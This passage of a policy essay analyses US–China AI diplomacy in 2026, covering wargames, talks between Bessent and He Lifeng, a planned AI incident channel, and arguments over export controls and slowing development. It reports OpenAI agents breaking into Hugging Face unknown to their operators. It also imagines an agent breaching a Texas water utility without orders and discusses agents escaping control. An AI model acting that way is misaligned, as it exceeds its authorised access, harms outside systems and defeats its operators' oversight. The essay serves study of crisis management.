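Players also have nothing at stake. A former deputy secretary who recommends an assertive response to China in a game loses no soldiers and faces no voters. This could make players more willing to attack than real leaders. It could also make them calmer, because they are not frightened, exhausted or worried about their families. Neither the size nor the direction of the error is known, because there has been no real AI crisis between great powers to compare the games with.

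The scenarios encourage players to take AGI seriously. Players in the Day After AGI exercise have to accept for two hours that AI can cause a national emergency, whereas many real officials would doubt this for the first days of a crisis. RAND paid for the Robot Insurgency work partly with gifts from donors such as Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, who also fund research on catastrophic risks from AI. RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings, but researchers and funders who worry about AGI are more likely to choose scenarios in which it matters.

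### What recurs

Several of these works link aggression to the belief that AGI rewards whoever gets it first, but some support the link better than others. In Root's models and in Burdette and Demelash's study, the researchers assume this belief and work out its consequences. Two Moonshots is better evidence because its players reached their own conclusions about AGI, and the more aggressive ones shared this belief. Intelligence Rising adds that players may act out of fear of losing as well as hope of winning.

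Shared danger makes cooperation more attractive in both RAND's Robot Insurgency and Root's last model, but real governments would be less sure that the danger was shared. RAND's players learned for certain that no state had ordered the attack, and Root's governments know that the risk threatens them both. By contrast, OpenAI did not at first know that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. In a crisis, Washington and Beijing would each need to persuade the other that the danger was shared, at a time when either might suspect a trick.

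RAND plans to repeat Robot Insurgency with players who can quickly find out who launched the attack. If those players stop considering a mobilisation against China, better forensic tools would be a strong candidate for investment. If they still lean towards it, the problem is what they already believe about China, and faster information will help less.

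## Ways to narrow the security frame, and the case for keeping it

The two governments have tried to reduce the risk of conflict over AI mainly by talking. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California in November 2023 to open official talks on AI, and delegations met in Geneva the following May. The Americans objected to China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American technology restrictions, and no second meeting followed.

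In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* treats this statement as the forerunner of later promises about military AI. The promise was easy to make because neither leader wanted a machine to have that power, and neither side could inspect the other's command system. But it gave officials in each capital an answer to any colleague who claimed that the other side was automating its nuclear forces.

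### Talks under Trump

Trump and Xi agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety at their Beijing summit in May 2026. *US can hold AI talks with China* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted a protocol on best practices that would keep powerful models away from terrorists and other non-state actors. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) cites former American officials who think the talks would also show Washington China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That is a good reason for Washington to attend, but it could confirm some Chinese officials' suspicion that such exchanges are a form of intelligence gathering.

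Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, led the first dialogue on AI in New York that September, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that they held it as part of their regular trade consultations. This arrangement moves AI some way towards desecuritisation, because trade negotiators are used to bargaining over conflicting interests. It also exposes the AI talks to every quarrel over tariffs and minerals, and puts economic officials in charge of a subject that includes weapons.

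### One agreement with two names

Xi's state visit to Washington followed a few days later. As it ended, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the two presidents had reached no formal AI agreement. Late that night the White House issued a *Fact Sheet* (2026) announcing a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. Each government described the outcome in its own words.

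The White House and Xinhua accounts of the US–China dialogue nearly match in substance. The White House announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", with the next exchange due by November (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gave the same purpose and put the next round in November. Both announced a channel for incidents, but neither defined an incident.

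The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", or SI, instead of artificial intelligence. Xinhua used "artificial intelligence" throughout and did not mention any agreement on the name.

Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, whereas researchers reserve the word for machines far more capable than people. If the term is taken literally, an "SI incident" would exclude the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents, which is the kind of incident the channel should cover. A Chinese official who sees "super intelligence" in both a safety agreement and a chip control could also conclude that Washington believes it is close to building such a machine. The channel could still work if the people who operate it agree on what they must report.

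### What happened in November

On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that the presidents' coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said the two sides had agreed to establish the incident channel, which suggests it was not yet working.

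Trump and Xi met on 19 November, three days after Washington announced its remote access rule. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account included promises of more cooperation on AI and an action plan for "strategic stability", but that neither side announced a major breakthrough.

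The next day Bessent described a more specific agreement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he told CNBC the presidents wanted humans involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". He then spoke of "major military actions", and later of "major" operations. These promises differ in scope, because a drone that chooses which truck to hit makes a military decision, but few commanders would call one strike a major operation.

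VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. The Chinese foreign ministry wrote about human control over AI but did not mention limits on military systems. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander would have to confirm each attack or could simply approve the whole operation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to depend on a machine's recommendations. Bessent's account is good evidence that the presidents discussed the subject but weak evidence that they agreed on a rule.

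The AI dialogue was separate from the presidents' meeting. The Taiwanese news site UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both governments had confirmed the next session for 27 November. Public reporting up to early December does not establish whether officials met that day or, if they did, what they agreed. UDN gave the deadline as the fourth quarter, so a session in December would meet that deadline but miss the November date both governments announced.

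### How an incident channel would work

If an AI agent run by a Chinese company broke into the control system of a Texas water utility without being told to, an incident channel would let Beijing explain the break-in to Washington before American officials decided it was sabotage.

Beijing would have to learn of a serious AI incident before it could warn Washington. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would need rules requiring its large AI companies to report serious incidents. Existing laws cover part of this. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 give operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report a serious cyber security incident. California gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to a state office, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. A warning that reached Washington after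 15 days would be too late to help in a crisis that began on the first day.

The two governments would also need a threshold for notifying each other. Triolo thinks a likely threshold is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm. If the agent in Texas only read some files, Beijing would have to report it under Triolo's threshold but not under Chan's.

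Each threshold has a drawback. Triolo's would produce early warnings, but as companies release more agents, there could be so many warnings that nobody would treat them as urgent. Under Chan's, the channel would go unused until the water had stopped running, when Americans would be least inclined to believe an explanation. The governments could use both thresholds, with technical staff exchanging routine notices of intrusions and senior officials hearing only about serious harm. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, thinks news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

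Each government also needs people who can answer the other's messages about an AI incident. Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff, either in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. Bessent and He Lifeng can lead a dialogue, but neither can judge from server logs, at short notice, whether an AI agent has escaped its operators' control. The staff would need named counterparts, an agreed language and authority to reply without waiting for a minister.

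The hardest part is deciding what to reveal. A warning reveals what a model can do, and the victim's reply reveals which intrusions the victim can detect. A first notice could contain only the time of the intrusion, the addresses of the computers involved, instructions for blocking the agent and whether the company had shut it down. That would be enough for the engineers to stop the damage. But a government that had ordered the attack could send the same notice as cover. To be believed, Beijing would have to hand over records that a guilty government would want to withhold, which are also the most likely to contain secrets. Triolo told VOA that the channel's survival in tense periods would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

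Governments can also stop using a communication channel. Under a 1998 agreement, the American and Chinese armed forces meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. The meetings stopped in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and did not resume until April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. An AI channel could close in the same way during a dispute over Taiwan, when a false alarm would be most dangerous.

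The military talks have since become routine. The two armed forces met in Shanghai during the week of the Shenzhen summit, and a separate group on crisis communication held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Linking these officers, who already know each other, to the AI channel would give each government a second way to pass on a warning if the trade officials stopped speaking.

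An incident channel would interrupt the path to conflict at the point where leaders interpret an event. It would not prevent a deliberate attack or change the belief that the other country is racing to dominate. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks September's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship can bear. The White House has also set a limit on dialogue. In a post Stan quotes, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that it could not be allowed to "drift toward global governance".

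### Proposals that go further

Michael Mazarr of RAND helped write its early critique of MAIM, the scheme for deterrence by sabotage. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he proposes restraint, assurance and resilience. Restraint applies to a government's own policy, and could mean forgoing a secret crash programme for superintelligence, for example. Assurance addresses how a rival interprets that policy, and could include letting outsiders see how a company uses its largest data centres. Resilience lowers the stakes, because a country that can keep its power grid and armed forces working has less to fear from someone else's breakthrough.

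These measures depend on each other. Restraint will not calm a rival that cannot see it, and Washington already struggles to tell Chinese commercial projects from military ones. Assurances are also weakest when they matter most, since a country with a decisive advantage could break its promises with little fear of punishment. Even resilience can look threatening. During the Cold War, each superpower worried that missile defences and shelters might let the other strike first and survive retaliation. A hardened power grid is less alarming than a missile shield, but a government that protected its own data centres while mapping its rival's would give that rival reason to wonder whether it was planning an attack.

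RAND's AGI Rideout strategy, by Frelinger and Mueller, relies mainly on resilience. In nuclear strategy, a country that can ride out a first strike does not have to launch on warning. By analogy, a country that expected to survive a rival's AGI would not have to win the race or bomb the rival's laboratories.

The worked case of the declining state shows how much preparation could achieve. Its leaders valued war now at 0.5, peace without a large shift in power at 1, and subjugation after a large shift at −5. They attacked if they thought the chance of such a shift was above about 14 per cent. If preparation raised the worst peacetime outcome from −5 to −2, peace with a large shift would be worth 1 + 0.9 × (−2) = −0.8, and the leaders would tolerate a chance of about 28 per cent. If preparation raised that outcome to −0.5, peace with a large shift would be worth 1 + 0.9 × (−0.5) = 0.55, slightly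 more than war, so they would not attack even if they were certain of the shift. Moderate protection therefore helps while leaders are unsure whether AGI will bring a large shift, but once they are convinced, only nearly complete protection keeps them from attacking.

A government pursuing Rideout would also have to prepare for weapons nobody has seen. Backup power, separate computer networks and stocks of medicine would be useful in many emergencies, but they will not much reassure a leader who believes superintelligence can defeat any defence. Rideout does not fully address the leading country's motive to attack, which worries Burdette and Demelash more. That country would also have to believe it could live safely with a rival that had AGI.

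In a 2025 RAND paper, Michael Chase and William Marcellino instead ask where the two countries have incentives to cooperate on five problems that AGI could create for national security: wonder weapons, shifts in the balance of power, non-experts who can make weapons of mass destruction, artificial agents that act on their own, and general instability. A new weapon gives its owner an edge, so each government has a reason to get it first. A terrorist with an engineered virus, or an agent that nobody controls, could hurt both countries, and neither gains by letting the other face it alone.

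Dividing AI into separate problems could stop leaders from treating every question about it as part of one contest for survival. Washington could withhold chips and still exchange warnings with Beijing about a model that explains how to culture a pathogen. Bessent's aim in May, to keep models away from non-state actors, fits this approach. But the problems involve the same technology. To show Beijing how it tests a model for biological dangers, an American company might have to reveal what biological information the model can provide. An agent that escapes its operators may use the same hacking skills that an armed force wants. The two governments could also share an interest but disagree about who should bear the burden. China could agree that open-weight models might help terrorists and still refuse to restrict the ones its companies use to win customers.

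The most modest proposal is a shared vocabulary of AI risk, suggested by a contributor at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a state think tank in Beijing. The dispute over "super intelligence" shows the need for one, as do two ambiguous Chinese terms. *Anquan* covers both safety and security, and *tongyong* can cause a Chinese document about general-purpose AI to be misread as one about AGI. An agreed list could define an incident, a loss of control and the human involvement that Bessent described, so that officials reading a warning would know how serious it was.

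In a precedent from nuclear diplomacy, China led the five recognised nuclear powers in writing a glossary of nuclear terms, which they published in 2015. It gave diplomats a common reference, but China went on to enlarge its arsenal and the five continued to disagree about what deterrence required. A shared vocabulary can prevent quarrels that come from translation, but it cannot help if Beijing understands exactly what Washington means by "as large of a lead as possible" and objects to it.

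### Whether a lead gives time for safety

These proposals assume that the security frame causes much of the danger. Defenders of the frame can answer that AI may really be dangerous, that China may intend to use it against the United States, and that a country that stopped treating AI as a security matter would be less prepared for both.

Dario Amodei's proposal to slow down AI development while keeping the restrictions on China gives a reason to keep the security frame that does not depend on dominating anyone. A company with a rival just behind it can't slow down for long without losing its lead. If the restrictions keep the rival further back, the leader has time to test its models and fix the problems it finds.

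The size of this benefit depends on the lead. Suppose American developers are three months ahead and decide to work at half speed, while Chinese developers carry on as before. The Chinese developers would catch up after six months. The Americans would have made three months' progress in that time, so they would have gained three months for safety work. With a one-year lead, they would gain a year. If controls also slowed Chinese developers by a quarter, the three-month lead would last twelve months at half speed and provide six extra months.

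The arithmetic therefore supports Amodei's decision to combine a slowdown with controls. His case is stronger if Chinese companies rely on copying American models, because a slower leader would give them less to copy. But the gain is small at the estimated gap of two to three months, and the controls have to work about as well as their supporters hope.

A lead also helps safety only if someone uses it for safety. An American company that slowed down could lose customers to a domestic rival long before it lost them to DeepSeek. Trump rejected the slowdown, and a government that wants the largest possible lead would not want to give any of it up. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in controls on its Chinese competitors, which gives Beijing a reason to doubt Amodei, though it does not make him wrong.

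Beijing cannot tell whether the United States wants its lead for testing or for dominance. If the lead grew, Chinese leaders might be less confident of catching up and have more reason to consider sabotage. The United States could reduce this risk by committing to specific delays, such as a minimum testing period before a company uses a stronger model to build the next one, and letting outsiders verify them. Amodei's argument for keeping a lead is sound if the country has already agreed how to use that lead, but weak otherwise.

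### Whether strength brings China to the table

According to Avcioglu, Bessent said at the Beijing summit that the Chinese were willing to have "wholesome discussions" on AI because the United States was ahead, and that he doubted the same talks would happen if China led by as much. In November he told CNBC that the American lead was also the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

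Events since 2023 give him little support. Asia Society estimates that the American lead has shrunk, yet the 2026 talks produced a dialogue and a planned channel, whereas the earlier Geneva talks produced one meeting. Two cases prove little, however, and by 2026 the presidency had changed hands and AI agents had begun breaking into other people's systems. McGuire told a panel that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks about cooperation.

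Cold War history supports both sides. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, when the United States had far more nuclear weapons, but they did not agree to limit long-range missiles until 1972, after the Soviet Union had nearly caught up. A weaker power may accept a hotline that requires no concession but refuse a limit that would keep it behind. By that reasoning, an American lead in AI is compatible with a channel for handling incidents but could obstruct an agreement on how fast to develop the technology.

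The threat of tighter export controls might also deter China from hacking or military pressure. The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking, which followed American pressure, shows that this can work. After the remote access rule, Beijing threatened countermeasures but welcomed Trump with unusual warmth. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that China needed to stop a "spiral of additional export controls" and saw Trump as its best option. If she is right, which is plausible, the pressure gave Beijing a reason to bargain.

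But a threat deters only if the rival can avoid the penalty by behaving differently. In 2015 China could do so by stopping certain kinds of hacking. Washington has attached no such condition to its controls on AI chips, which aim to limit what China can build, so no change in Beijing's behaviour would clearly end them. Their main effect is to deny China computing power. Bessent also noted a "paucity of orders" from China for Nvidia's H200 as the country develops its own chips, according to AsiaOne. He thinks China is many years behind, but if buyers are already turning away, the threat to withhold the chip is less effective.

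Controls and talks can at least coexist. Trump and Xi met three days after the remote access rule, and Bessent insisted that competition would not affect the understanding on military AI. But that understanding required little of either side. A limit on training or an inspection of data centres would be harder to negotiate alongside controls, because Chinese officials would have to accept it from a government still trying to hold back their industry.

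### Alarm as a basis for agreement

Security language can name a shared danger as the threat, rather than another country. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared in 1985 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They treated nuclear war as a danger to both countries without claiming to trust each other, and two years later they signed a treaty abolishing a class of missiles.

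The incident channel came partly from the same kind of alarm. According to Stan, the Americans proposed alerts for AI incidents that threatened national security at the talks before September's summit. If both governments had regarded rogue agents as a matter for company engineers, a treasury secretary and a vice-premier would probably not have spent a weekend discussing them. Shared danger also made the players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise more inclined to cooperate with China.

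Warnings about AI help less when leaders hear only how powerful the technology will be. Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, declared in a 2025 advertisement that America had to win the AI war. On 22 November he published an essay warning against a "handover" of society to AI. VOA reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari responded by calling on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. In a speech in Shenzhen reported the same week, Trump called the technology "almost completely good" and opposed any "globalist regulation" of it.

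Alarm can support an agreement only if both governments fear the same thing and each thinks the other fears it too. The public statements of 2026 only partly meet that condition. Xi wants AI kept under human control, which for the Communist Party includes control over what AI tells people. Bessent talks about terrorists, accidents and Chinese hackers. Both sets of concerns include an AI agent that attacks without orders, so a joint exercise on that problem would be a reasonable place to start. Each side would also learn how quickly the other government could find out what its own companies' AI had done.
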